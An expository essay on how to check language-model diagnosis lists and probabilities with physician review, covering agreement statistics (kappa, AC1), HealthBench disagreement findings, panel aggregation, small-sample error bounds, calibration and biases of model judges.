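The main objection to item-level review is that it can count reasonable differences as errors. Physicians often disagree widely about a probability, so a reviewer who marks every departure from their own figure will reject many good lists. If a reviewer wrongly rejected each defensible entry 10% of the time, independently of the others, 47% of six-entry lists with only defensible entries would get at least one mark. The all-or-nothing scoring of differentials has a similar problem, because it treats an extra diagnosis as a failure even if a physician might defend it.

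Reviewers can reduce this problem by giving a range of acceptable probabilities for each entry instead of a single figure. Liao and colleagues used a "questionable" category, and Chen and colleagues had a grade for suboptimal but defensible decisions. Rating harm separately also helps reviewers distinguish an unusual probability for a muscle strain from an error that could lead a physician to miss a clot.

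Ranges don't fully answer the objection, because a reviewer could make them so wide that hardly anything fails, or adjust them to fit the model's answer. The reviewer should therefore set the ranges before seeing the model's percentages, and researchers should publish them so that readers can judge whether they are too wide.

### A form that records both

A combined form can collect the information in this order:

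1. The reviewer reads the case and writes their own distribution.
2. The form shows the names of the model's entries without percentages, and the reviewer gives an acceptable range for each.
3. The form shows the model's percentages, and the reviewer rates the whole list from 1 to 5.
4. The reviewer judges each entry, rates the potential harm of relying on it, and names the finding behind any objection.
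5. The reviewer notes any missing condition and any group of entries whose total looks wrong.
6. The reviewer may change the overall rating, and the form keeps both versions.

The overall rating comes before the item judgments because judging the entries one by one could change it. For Model B, the fourth step might look like this:

| Entry | Model B | Acceptable range | Judgment | Potential harm |
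|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-wall pain | 55% | 35–65% | Reasonable | None |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0% | 2–10% | Too low | Severe |
| Pneumonia or pleurisy | 25% | 15–35% | Reasonable | None |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 5% | 2–10% | Reasonable | None |
| Pericarditis | 5% | 2–10% | Reasonable | None |
| Other | 10% | 8–20% | Reasonable | None |

The reviewer could write "nothing in the case rules out a clot" next to pulmonary embolism. If the reviewer then lowers the overall rating from 4 to 2, the form shows that they at first overlooked or underestimated the error.

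If Model B had left pulmonary embolism off its list instead of giving it 0%, the reviewer would have recorded the omission in the fifth step.

A study that uses this form can report the average overall rating, the share of lists with at least one serious error, and the average first rating of those lists. If that last figure is close to the average for the other lists, the overall rating did little to identify the faulty ones.

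## When reviewers disagree

When two physicians complete the same review form, some of their verdicts on the entries will differ. One may reject the model's 25% probability for pulmonary embolism while the other accepts it. The researchers then need a way to measure how much their reviewers agree and a rule for deciding whether the model was wrong.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of judgments on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two people who call nearly everything plausible will agree most of the time even if neither reads the cases.

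Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each verdict.

Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 entries:

| | Reviewer 2: plausible | Reviewer 2: implausible |
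|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: plausible** | 90 | 5 |
| **Reviewer 1: implausible** | 5 | 0 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 entries, so raw agreement is 90%. Each reviewer calls 95 entries plausible, so by chance they would both say "plausible" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both say "implausible" 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If the reviewers had instead agreed on 45 plausible and 45 implausible entries, and disagreed on the other ten with each calling five of them plausible, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

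Kappa can fall because the model improved. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so nearly every verdict is "plausible" and the agreement expected by chance rises. A reader who compares kappas from reviews of a good model and a bad one could wrongly conclude that the good model's reviewers were careless.

The −0.05 is still a warning. The two physicians objected to ten entries between them but never to the same one, so the table gives no evidence that they recognise the same faults. Reporting agreement separately for each verdict makes this clear. Of the 190 "plausible" verdicts, 180 (95%) matched the other reviewer's, while none of the ten "implausible" verdicts did.

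Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, gives a low estimate of chance agreement when one verdict dominates. In this example, the estimate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.89. Kappa for the same 100 pairs of verdicts is −0.05. Because two accepted measures can differ this much, a study should publish the table of counts along with the coefficient.

Other measures suit other kinds of judgment:

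| Measure | What the reviewers provide | Effect of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (two reviewers), Fleiss' kappa (more than two) | Separate categories | Counts as full disagreement |
| Weighted kappa, Gwet's AC2 | Ordered categories | Counts as partial disagreement |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Depends on the size of the difference |
| Average overlap | Ranked lists | Depends on how much the top one, two and three entries have in common |
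| Total variation distance | Complete distributions | Depends on how much probability would have to move |

Kappa is a poor measure of agreement on probabilities because the probabilities have to be grouped into categories first. With a cutoff at 10%, kappa counts reviewers who give 9% and 11% as disagreeing, and reviewers who give 11% and 49% as agreeing.

### Sources of disagreement in HealthBench

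The largest body of evidence on why physicians disagree about AI answers comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models respond to health questions. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then marked whether the answer met one written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians were not asked to judge diagnosis lists or probabilities.

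The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case pairs one answer with one criterion. Because they marked 77% of judgments as "met", they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their raw agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4%, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8%, which they attribute to the individual case, is all the variation their statistical model left unexplained, because it had terms only for the physician and the criterion. It therefore includes differences in answer quality that all physicians would recognise, as well as disagreement about the same answer.

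The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of each share. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance between verdicts on the same case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Leniency explains only 0.004 of the 0.11. The other 0.106 or so is disagreement within the remainder of 0.148, and makes up roughly 70% of that remainder. The other 30% reflects differences between cases on which physicians agreed.

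The 2.4% means that a study can't remove much disagreement by excluding unusually strict or lenient reviewers. When the researchers dropped the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The 2.4% does not mean, however, that physicians are interchangeable. Two physicians who each pass 77% of the answers are equally lenient, but they could still disagree on up to 46% of them.

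The medical specialty of the question also made little difference. Disagreement varied somewhat across 26 specialties, but none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Physicians did not agree more when judging cases in their own field, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

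Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. For 8,526 cases, other physicians had already recorded whether the question was uncertain and why. Reviewers split on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out relevant details, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that more detail would not have resolved it, they split on 13.4%.

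This suggests that the case text for the chest-pain list should state whether someone examined the patient's legs or asked about recent surgery. Otherwise one reviewer may assume a normal examination while another allows for a swollen leg. Adding these details might reduce disagreement only modestly, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The finding about medical uncertainty may not apply to probabilities. Two physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, and give it the same mark for that reason, while one puts the probability of a clot at 5% and the other at 25%.

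Researchers might save time by sending only the contentious cases to a second reviewer if they could identify those cases in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict them from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, but reached an AUROC of only 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. A numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

### Eight clinicians and a risk calculator

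Individual clinicians differed far more in Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*. Eight clinicians followed European Society of Cardiology guidelines to sort 30 invented patients into three categories of cardiovascular risk. Three senior cardiologists had set the reference category for each patient, resolving initial disagreements about three of the 30 by discussion.

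The eight clinicians' weighted kappas against this reference ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The pooled kappa was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.67. Agreement among the clinicians themselves, measured by AC2, was 0.44. None of them placed a patient two categories away from the reference.

These results are compatible with the small physician effect in HealthBench, because that effect measured only how lenient each physician was. Each wrong category lowers a clinician's kappa against a reference, even when errors in opposite directions leave the clinician's average unchanged. Thirty patients are also too few to measure one clinician's kappa precisely, so chance probably widened the range of kappas.

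The task itself may explain some of the spread. For 20 of the 30 patients, the guidelines require a score calculated from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, with cut-offs that depend on age. A clinician who estimates the score instead of calculating it can reach a different category without disagreeing about anything medical.

The language models in the study extracted the necessary numbers almost perfectly, but the categories they assigned to those 20 patients had weighted kappas of only 0.15 to 0.61. When Ferreira Santos and colleagues entered the same extracted numbers into a spreadsheet, the kappas rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. They did not run the same check on the clinicians' answers.

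Physicians checking the probabilities in a differential diagnosis have to combine how common each condition is with the evidence from several findings. If they do this in their heads, some of their disagreement will come from arithmetic errors. Giving them all the same published frequencies and a simple Bayes calculator would show how much disagreement remains.

### Panels and single dermatologists

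Combining several opinions makes the result more repeatable. Liu, Jain and colleagues tested this in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), while building a Google system that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs and medical history. Two panels of three dermatologists reviewed the same 620 cases. Each dermatologist worked alone, listing up to three diagnoses and rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined each panel's lists.

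The two panels had the same leading diagnosis in 73% of cases, compared with 62% for two single dermatologists, one from each panel. Average overlap, which compares the ranked lists, was 0.67 for the panels and 0.56 for the individuals. These figures are based on 26 common conditions and an "Other" category for the rest. With the full set of 421 conditions, agreement on the leading diagnosis dropped to 71% for panels and 58% for individuals, because dermatologists who named different rare conditions no longer matched under "Other".

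Agreement between the panels does not show that either was right. Most skin conditions are never confirmed by laboratory tests, and the study had no laboratory results to check the panels against. Both panels could have made the same error, as the practitioners did about pneumonia.

The definition of agreement can matter more than the number of reviewers. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, compared one dermatologist at a time with the other two who had seen the same photographs. The dermatologist's list shared at least one diagnosis with either colleague's list in 74.4% of comparisons, but the dermatologist's first choice matched the top diagnosis on the colleagues' combined list in only 28.6%. The best of the three models tested scored 68.4% on the first measure and 29.1% on the second.

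On the stricter measure, the model matched the dermatologists about as often as they matched each other. The model's 29.1% would look very poor on its own, but calling the model equal to a dermatologist would leave out how rarely the dermatologists agreed. The 78 cases were also harder than average. The public data combined the dermatologists' diagnoses into one list per case, and Dolphin and Knowles could work out who had written what in only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Publishing each reviewer's answers separately would have avoided losing the other 240.

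### Majority votes, medians and averages

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine verdicts. If two of three physicians call the 25% too high, the study records it as too high. But a two-to-one vote is then recorded the same way as a unanimous one. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) make this point about labels on medical images in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*. Under a majority vote, a finding that 6 of 10 experts report counts the same as one that all 10 report. When they scored image classifiers against the share of experts who reported a finding, the classifiers' ranking often changed, sometimes including first place. They do not claim to know whether the new ranking would lead to better care.

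If reviewers give probabilities, a study can take the median, or middle value, for each entry. Suppose five physicians put pulmonary embolism at 3%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 20%. The median is 5% and the average is 8.2%. If the highest figure were 60% instead, the average would rise to 16.2% but the median would not change.

The medians of reviewers' probabilities for each diagnosis may not add up to 100%. If three reviewers divide their probability among three diagnoses as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60, the medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, a total of 70%. Averages always add up to 100% (here they are 33%, 40% and 27%), but one extreme reviewer can move them a long way. Researchers who use medians have to rescale them to total 100% and report that they did.

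### Inverse-rank weights

Many reviewers supply a ranked list without percentages. Liu and colleagues turned such lists into a distribution by giving each diagnosis a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so a first choice gets 1, a second 1/2 and a third 1/3. Adding each diagnosis's weights across reviewers and dividing by the total of all weights gives shares that add up to 100%.

Three short lists for the chest-pain case work out as follows:

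| Diagnosis | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-wall pain | 1st: 1 | 2nd: 1/2 | 1st: 1 | 2.50 | 52% |
| Pneumonia or pleurisy | 2nd: 1/2 | 1st: 1 | Not listed: 0 | 1.50 | 31% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 3rd: 1/3 | Not listed: 0 | 2nd: 1/2 | 0.83 | 17% |

If Reviewer 3 were equally confident about chest-wall pain and pulmonary embolism, each would get 0.75, the average of the weights for first and second place, and pulmonary embolism would rise to 22%. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly different formula, in which diagnoses tied for first place share a weight of 1, and this gives pulmonary embolism 19%. Researchers therefore have to report which rule they used.

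These shares are a convenient summary of the rankings, but they are not the physicians' probabilities. A physician who had 90%, 9% and 1% in mind would write the same list as one who had 40%, 35% and 25% in mind, and the method would convert both lists to 55%, 27% and 18%. Even if all three chest-pain reviewers put pulmonary embolism at 5% or less, the method would still give it 17%, which would make a model's 25% look only a little high. The method also gives longer lists more influence. Reviewer 1's three entries have a total weight of 1.83, while a reviewer sure enough to name only one diagnosis would contribute 1.

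Inverse-rank weights are useful for comparing ranked lists but are a poor standard for judging percentages. Reviewers who can write a ranked list can usually give each entry a probability, which makes converting ranks to weights unnecessary.

### Keeping the spread

A study can also keep every reviewer's answer instead of reducing them to one. Stutz and colleagues measured what a single answer leaves out by applying conformal prediction to the dermatology cases. This method returns a set of possible diagnoses large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. When they treated the panel's top diagnosis as the truth and aimed for 73%, the sets contained it about 73% of the time. But on average the sets covered only 62% of the weight the dermatologists had given to all their diagnoses, and in one example they left out melanoma, a skin cancer that some of the dermatologists had listed.

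To correct this, the researchers drew the "true" diagnosis for each case at random, in proportion to its weight. Coverage of the dermatologists' opinions then reached 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 diagnoses to 4.57. Since the weights came from ranks, both coverage figures would change with a different weighting. The figures also measure how well the sets reflect expert opinion, not how often the sets contain the disease the patient has.

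The share of reviewers who name a diagnosis is not the probability that the patient has it. If one dermatologist in four names melanoma first, melanoma gets 25% of the vote. But it gets none if all four give it a 25% probability and consider a harmless mole more likely.

Keeping the spread of reviewers' probabilities can reveal an error that an average would hide. Suppose half the reviewers put pulmonary embolism at 5% and the other half at 45%. The average is 25%, which matches the model's figure even though no reviewer believes it. The two groups may have read the case differently or assumed different kinds of clinic, and the researchers need to find out which before they can judge the model.

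### Adjudication and the 20 disputed cases

Adjudication, by discussion or a further expert, aims to resolve the disagreement instead of averaging over it. This works well if one reviewer overlooked a finding, but less well if the more senior or confident person wins the discussion. In either case, the result looks more certain than the reviewers' original opinions.

A further round of review can also overturn an agreed answer, as in Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. Pairs of specialists diagnosed 300 cases from the records of a large public hospital in Johannesburg, first separately and then by discussion, and their agreed diagnoses served as the reference for ten models. The two most senior panels then rediagnosed 20 cases in which the specialists and the models disagreed most. Bassett and colleagues report that these new diagnoses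 agreed more with the models' combined diagnoses than with those of the first panels.

This is good evidence that an expert panel can be wrong when a model contradicts it. The researchers chose the cases by the size of the disagreement, not by who seemed to be right, so the selection did not obviously favour the models. But because they chose the cases this way, we can infer little from the result about the other 280. Suppose the models were right in 14 of the 20 disputes (70%) and the panels in the other 6, and both were equally accurate elsewhere. The models' accuracy over all 300 cases would then be only 2.7 percentage points higher than the panels'. The 300 were not typical either, because the researchers had picked 161 of them for strong disagreement between the models and the ward's original diagnosis.

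The models may also have had an advantage because their answer combined several systems, which cancels out some individual mistakes, while each panel had only two specialists. The senior physicians saw both earlier diagnoses before making their own, so the models' answer could have swayed them toward it, as suggestions did in the anchoring experiments. Choosing the cases with the most disagreement also can't uncover errors that the specialists and the models share.

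The study compared diagnoses, not probabilities. Its procedure would suit a plausibility review if the senior physicians wrote down their own probability distributions first and also reviewed some cases on which the panel and the model agreed.

### Noise or several defensible answers

Researchers interpret disagreement between physicians in two main ways. One is as noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. Several findings support this view. Physicians disagreed more when information was missing, panels were more consistent than individuals, and a calculator removed most of the models' errors in cardiovascular risk. Physicians also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. Those who first diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) repeated the diagnosis only 53% of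 the time. Different answers from the same person about the same slide are hard to defend as considered views.

The other view is that some cases support more than one reasonable answer. Stutz and colleagues call the resulting disagreement "irresolvable" and argue that collecting more opinions would probably not reduce it. Reviewers of a diagnosis distribution likely disagree in this way because evidence is thin and assumptions are unstated. For example, published likelihood ratios for a finding may vary widely, and a short case text may fit patients in both a family practice and a referral hospital.

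Specifying the patient population on the form resolves part of the dispute. Among all patients at a given kind of clinic who match the case text, some fixed share has a pulmonary embolism, so estimates of 5% and 25% can't both be accurate. But nobody in the review knows that share, so either estimate can be defensible and still be wrong, whether it comes from a reviewer or a model.

The two views lead to different rules for calling a model's probability wrong. If the spread is noise, the best standard is the combined estimate. The five reviewers above gave a median of 5% for pulmonary embolism, so a model that gives 20% or 25% is wrong. If every carefully considered answer is defensible, the standard is the range from 3% to 20%, so a model that gives 20% passes and one that gives 25% narrowly fails. The second rule also becomes more lenient as the panel grows, because adding a physician can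 only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

Researchers can find out which rule fits a case by asking the reviewers to explain and repeat their estimates. Suppose the physician who gave 20% had thought the patient was recovering from surgery, which the case does not mention. Correcting that mistake lowers the highest estimate to 8%, so the model's 25% is clearly too high. If the physician was instead thinking of a referral clinic where clots are common, the form should name the clinic and all five reviewers should estimate again. If their estimates still differ, researchers have a reason to accept a range.

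Giving reviewers some of the same cases again a few weeks later would show how much each reviewer's estimates vary for the same case. If five reviewers' estimates for an entry have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one reviewer's repeated estimates have a standard deviation of 6, then 36% of the variance (6²/10²) is inconsistency within a single person and doesn't need to be explained by defensible differences between reviewers.

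Until researchers have made these checks, it is fairest to label a probability "disputed" if some reviewers accept it and others reject it. Recording it as correct or wrong would take one side of an unsettled disagreement and hide the other. If every reviewer rejects the model's 25%, and none can find evidence in the case that would raise their own estimate that far, researchers can call it implausible under either view, but only patients' outcomes could show that it is inaccurate.

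## What a small expert review can and cannot establish

Three physicians could review a model's diagnosis distributions for 20 cases and find no serious errors, even if the model makes a serious error in one case out of seven on average.

### No errors in 20 cases

If a share f of a model's lists contain a serious error, the chance that 20 randomly chosen lists contain none is (1 − f)²⁰. This chance is about 5% when f is 14%, and lower when f is higher. So if a review of 20 lists finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of lists gives a quick approximation, which is 15% here.

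The same formula gives the chance that a review of 20 cases will include a particular fault and the number of cases needed to raise that chance to 95%.

| Share of lists with the fault | Chance that 20 cases include it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

If a model wrongly gives pulmonary embolism a 0% probability in 1 of every 100 chest-pain lists, a small expert review will probably miss the error. A hospital that used the model for 10,000 chest-pain patients would receive about 100 lists with this error.

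The table's figures also hold only if the physicians recognise every fault they see. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of lists and each physician notices it only half the time, independently of the others. One physician reading 20 cases then has a 40% chance of finding it, and three reading the same cases have a 59% chance. The extra reviewers don't improve the chance if all three overlook the fault for the same reason, such as a shared belief that pneumonia is more common than it is.

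### Sixty ratings from 20 cases

Three physicians rating 20 lists produce 60 ratings, but these carry less information than 60 ratings of different lists. The physicians read the same case and the same percentages, so if one approves a list, the others probably will too. A standard correction for this clustering is:

effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per case and ρ is the within-case correlation, which is 0 if two ratings of the same case are no more alike than ratings of different cases, and 1 if they are always identical. With three ratings per case and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 60 ratings give about as much information as 30 independent ones. If 80% of the ratings are favourable, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points instead of 10.

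Each additional physician adds less information. Ten physicians would produce 200 ratings of the 20 cases, equivalent to about 36 independent ratings, and no number of physicians could bring that figure above 40 (20 / 0.5). Dividing 60 different cases among the three physicians would require the same number of ratings and avoid this loss, but nobody could measure how much the physicians disagree because they would have no cases in common. A reasonable compromise is to have two physicians rate some of the cases and one physician rate each of the others.

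The total number of judgments is even more misleading when physicians review each entry separately. With six entries per list, the three physicians make 360 judgments. If they reject no entries, dividing 3 by 360 makes the error rate appear to be below 1%. But they review only 20 lists, so the upper bound on the share of lists with a serious error is still 14%.

The correction also treats the three physicians as fixed, although they are a small sample too. Three stricter physicians might have rejected several of the lists. Measuring how much the result depends on who took part would require more reviewers, preferably from other hospitals.

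### Why plausibility ratings can't test calibration

Measuring calibration requires comparing stated probabilities with what happened to patients, and none of the 60 ratings includes an outcome. A physician who approves a 25% probability of pulmonary embolism is saying that it seems reasonable. If all three physicians approve the model's probability of embolism in every case, the review shows that they agree with its estimates, but they could all be wrong.

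Adding outcomes for the 20 patients would help only a little. Suppose the model gave each patient a 25% probability of embolism and five had one. The observed rate would match the model's probability, but its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) would run from 11% to 47%. These outcomes could not distinguish a true rate of 25% from one of 15% or 40%. They would still be strong evidence against the reviewer's 5%, because at that rate the chance that five or more of the 20 would have an embolism is only about 0.3%.

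A review of 20 varied cases might include only two or three patients with a stated probability near 25%, and a calibration plot drawn from such small groups would mostly reflect chance. Even if all 20 patients had a stated probability of 25% and the model were perfectly calibrated, the observed rate would differ from 25% by nearly 8 percentage points on average.

To estimate the true rate to within 5 points, investigators would need about 290 patients to whom the model gave roughly 25%. If one chest-pain patient in ten receives such a figure, they would have to follow about 2,900. They should:

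- enrol consecutive patients at a named type of clinic
- save the model's distribution before anyone knows the diagnosis
- establish the diagnosis in every patient by the same rules, without looking at the model's list

Including every patient matters because physicians usually order scans for the patients they are most worried about. The rate of embolism among scanned patients would therefore overstate the rate in the whole group, so the investigators would have to follow the unscanned patients long enough for a missed clot to become apparent. Gao and colleagues performed this general kind of outcome-based test when they compared stated probabilities with the diagnoses of 660 hospital patients.

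### Three small reviews and their claims

*Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) describes a chatbot based on GPT-4o that asks about symptoms and ranks 14 possible conditions. A revised version includes a June 2026 survey in which 17 physicians in Dhaka tried the chatbot on a simulated consultation and answered 18 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. None of the 306 ratings was below 3, and the average rating for the plausibility of the top conditions was 4.12. The paper describes these ratings as strong and consistent agreement that the system is useful.

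That is a fair summary of what these 17 physicians thought, but it is weak evidence about the chatbot's diagnoses. The 306 ratings are 18 impressions from each of 17 people. The physicians were not a random sample, and even if they had been, up to 16% of similar physicians might have given at least one rating below 3. They also knew that the research team had built the system, which Tabassum and Kaiser acknowledge could have made the ratings more favourable.

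The physicians also answered questions about the chatbot in general, not about a fixed set of lists. In a separate test on simulated patients, the chatbot ranked viral fever first in only a third of the cases where it was the right answer, and hepatitis B first in half of its cases. The average plausibility rating of 4.12 doesn't reflect either weakness. One survey question was about whether it was useful to see the top three conditions with confidence scores, but none was about whether the scores were right. Tabassum and Kaiser do say the system isn't ready for real patients, and 11 of the 17 physicians answered only "possibly" when asked about its future use in healthcare.

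In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a small expert review to check whether language models could replace physicians as judges. The experts reviewed AI-written case reports, which are detailed accounts of single patients for medical journals, rather than diagnosis lists. Five experts each reviewed six of 10 hospital cases, giving three reviews per case and 30 in total. The researchers compared each expert's scores with a model judge's scores for the same report and counted scores within two points of each other on a 10-point scale as agreement. The model agreed with the expert in 23 to 26 of the 30 comparisons, depending on which quality of the report they scored.

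Counting scores within two points of each other as agreement is generous, because an expert and a model that each picked a score from 6 to 9 at random would agree 87.5% of the time. The weighted kappas, from 0.69 to 0.76, are better evidence that the model's scores followed the experts'. But Chu and colleagues did not adjust for repeated cases or reviewers. For 24 agreements in 30 independent pairs, the 95% interval would be 63% to 90%. A within-case correlation of 0.5 would widen it to about 55% to 93%.

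The expert and the model also agreed in all 30 pairs that the report contained no hallucinations (invented content). This agreement can't show that the model would detect a hallucination, because the experts found none.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the agreement supports using model judges for large comparisons between systems, alongside clinician evaluation. Ten cases are too few to support that conclusion, but they do support the more modest claim that the judge's scores were usually close to the experts'. Some of the differences the judges then measured were much smaller than two points. For example, training raised one system's average from 64.4 to 67.8 out of 100, about a third of a point on the 10-point scale. Averaging over many cases reduces random error, but it does not remove a judge's bias toward a certain style of writing.

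In a larger blinded test in the same paper, 32 clinicians each saw five pairs of reports and tried to pick the AI-written one in each pair. Chu and colleagues report that 26 of them picked correctly in at most three pairs, and so did not consistently identify the source. The paper notes that guessing would give the same result. But the cut-off is lenient, because if clinicians had picked correctly 65% of the time, more than half would still have had three or fewer right. The total number of correct answers out of 160 would have been more informative.

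Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make a claim that fits their sample better. Five physicians answered 90 multiple-choice questions written by AI models, but did not rate any diagnosis lists or probabilities. The physicians got 85.6% right. Six models together scored 94.4%, with a question counted as correct if at least three of them answered it correctly. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Prem and colleagues state that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of 14 to 15 percentage points, and that it does not show physicians and models to be equally accurate.

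The physicians' 85.6% accuracy is still hard to interpret because it combines results from two procedures. Accuracy was 73% on the 30 questions that only one physician answered, and 92% on the 60 that two answered, with a third deciding when they disagreed. The overall figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of either a single physician or a panel, and it would have been different if the researchers had given more questions to two physicians.

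### The choice of cases and reviewers

The 14% bound applies only to cases like those the reviewers saw. It assumes a random sample of the patients the model will be used for, which small reviews rarely have. For a separate evaluation, Chu and colleagues collected 30 cases from 10 hospitals, choosing cases with sufficiently complete records and an existing report by clinicians. They needed both for their comparison, but a model may make more errors when records are incomplete.

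Covering several complaints in a small sample leaves few cases of each. If the 20 cases include five each of chest pain, abdominal pain, headache and fever, and reviewers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for each complaint is 45%. A review of 20 chest-pain cases gives a tighter bound for chest pain but no information about the other complaints. In either design, developers can't test the prompt on cases they have already used to improve it, because the changes may have corrected errors in those cases only.

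Reviewers from the research team are easy to recruit, but they know what the system is supposed to do and may want it to succeed. Nathwani rated a program built from his own knowledge. In the study by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, the clinician who checked for overcalls belonged to the research team. Prem and colleagues recruited physicians from a university hospital and a freelance platform, paid them the same regardless of their answers, and did not tell them which model had written each question. Some of the researchers worked at the same university, so not all the physicians were complete outsiders.

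A larger team does not remove this bias. If 10% of lists contain a serious error and loyal reviewers let half of those lists pass, they will report an error rate of about 5%, whether there are three reviewers or 30. One way to detect this bias is to add some lists with deliberate errors, without telling the reviewers which ones, and count how many they catch.

### Using models as judges

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers often have a language model do most of the rating. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, built a program that simulates patients' test results. On a test set of 863 patients, GPT-4o rated how closely the simulated results matched the real ones and whether they were consistent with each other. To limit costs, three physicians rated a random sample of 100 instances by the same rules. Random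 selection and shared rules let researchers compare the model's ratings directly with the physicians'.

A model judge can rate thousands of lists, but rating more lists does not reduce its bias. Suppose 5% of the lists contain a serious error, and the judge catches 70% of those but flags 10% of the sound lists. It will flag 13% of all lists (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10). After 10,000 lists, the 95% interval would be about 12.3% to 13.7%, which is narrow but far from the true rate of 5%.

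Researchers could correct the 13% if they knew how often the judge misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. To measure how often it misses errors, they need lists that physicians have found faulty, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about five. If the judge caught four of the five, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A physician review of 20 cases would probably include at most one faulty list.

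Model judges may also approve answers because they would have given the same ones. Prem and colleagues had the six models answer the questions and also rate the questions' medical accuracy. Four of the six were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top score if they had answered it correctly. The analysis allowed for differences between questions, so easy questions alone don't explain the pattern, although Prem and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove cause and effect. If the same problem affects diagnosis lists, a judge that would put pulmonary embolism at 25% will tend to rate another model's 25% as plausible.

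A judge may also favour models from its own family. Chu and colleagues used four judges that were also among the systems being scored. Only the Gemini judge scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports above those of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and every judge except Claude scored Claude's reports lowest of the three. Both exceptions involved differences of about half a point or less out of 100, and all four judges gave the highest score to the researchers' own full system. Prem and colleagues estimated same-family preferences of 0 to 11 percentage points, none statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging scores from judges in several families reduces the effect of such preferences, but it can't correct an error that all the judges share.

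### Stated probabilities and the model's decisions

Even a very large panel would be rating the percentages the model wrote, which may not determine its advice. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 25% probability of pulmonary embolism and recommends a scan for 50 of them. Of those 50, 20 have a clot, compared with 5 of the other 50. The 25% is perfectly calibrated, and physicians might find it plausible in every case. But the patients recommended for a scan had a 40% risk and the others had a 10% risk, so the model was using information about the patients that its percentages left out.

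Yamin and colleagues found extra information of this kind in the decisions of every model they tested, though only a little in the stronger models. They prove that a decision-maker who states their true belief and pursues their goals in a roughly consistent way would not reveal such information, however they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. Adjusting the stated percentages to match observed frequencies did not remove the extra information, so better calibration would not solve the problem.

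They also tested whether the models' decisions changed in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. With 200 cases per task, the decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Results for six others were compatible with a consistent direction but did not establish one, and Llama 4's decisions about children with fever did not change in a consistent direction. So the percentages were usually somewhat related to the advice but did not fully account for it.

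Another test checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model puts the probability of a clot at 45% if a patient's leg is swollen and 5% if it isn't, and gives a 10% chance of swelling. Before anyone examines the leg, its probability of a clot should be 9% (0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 5%). The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

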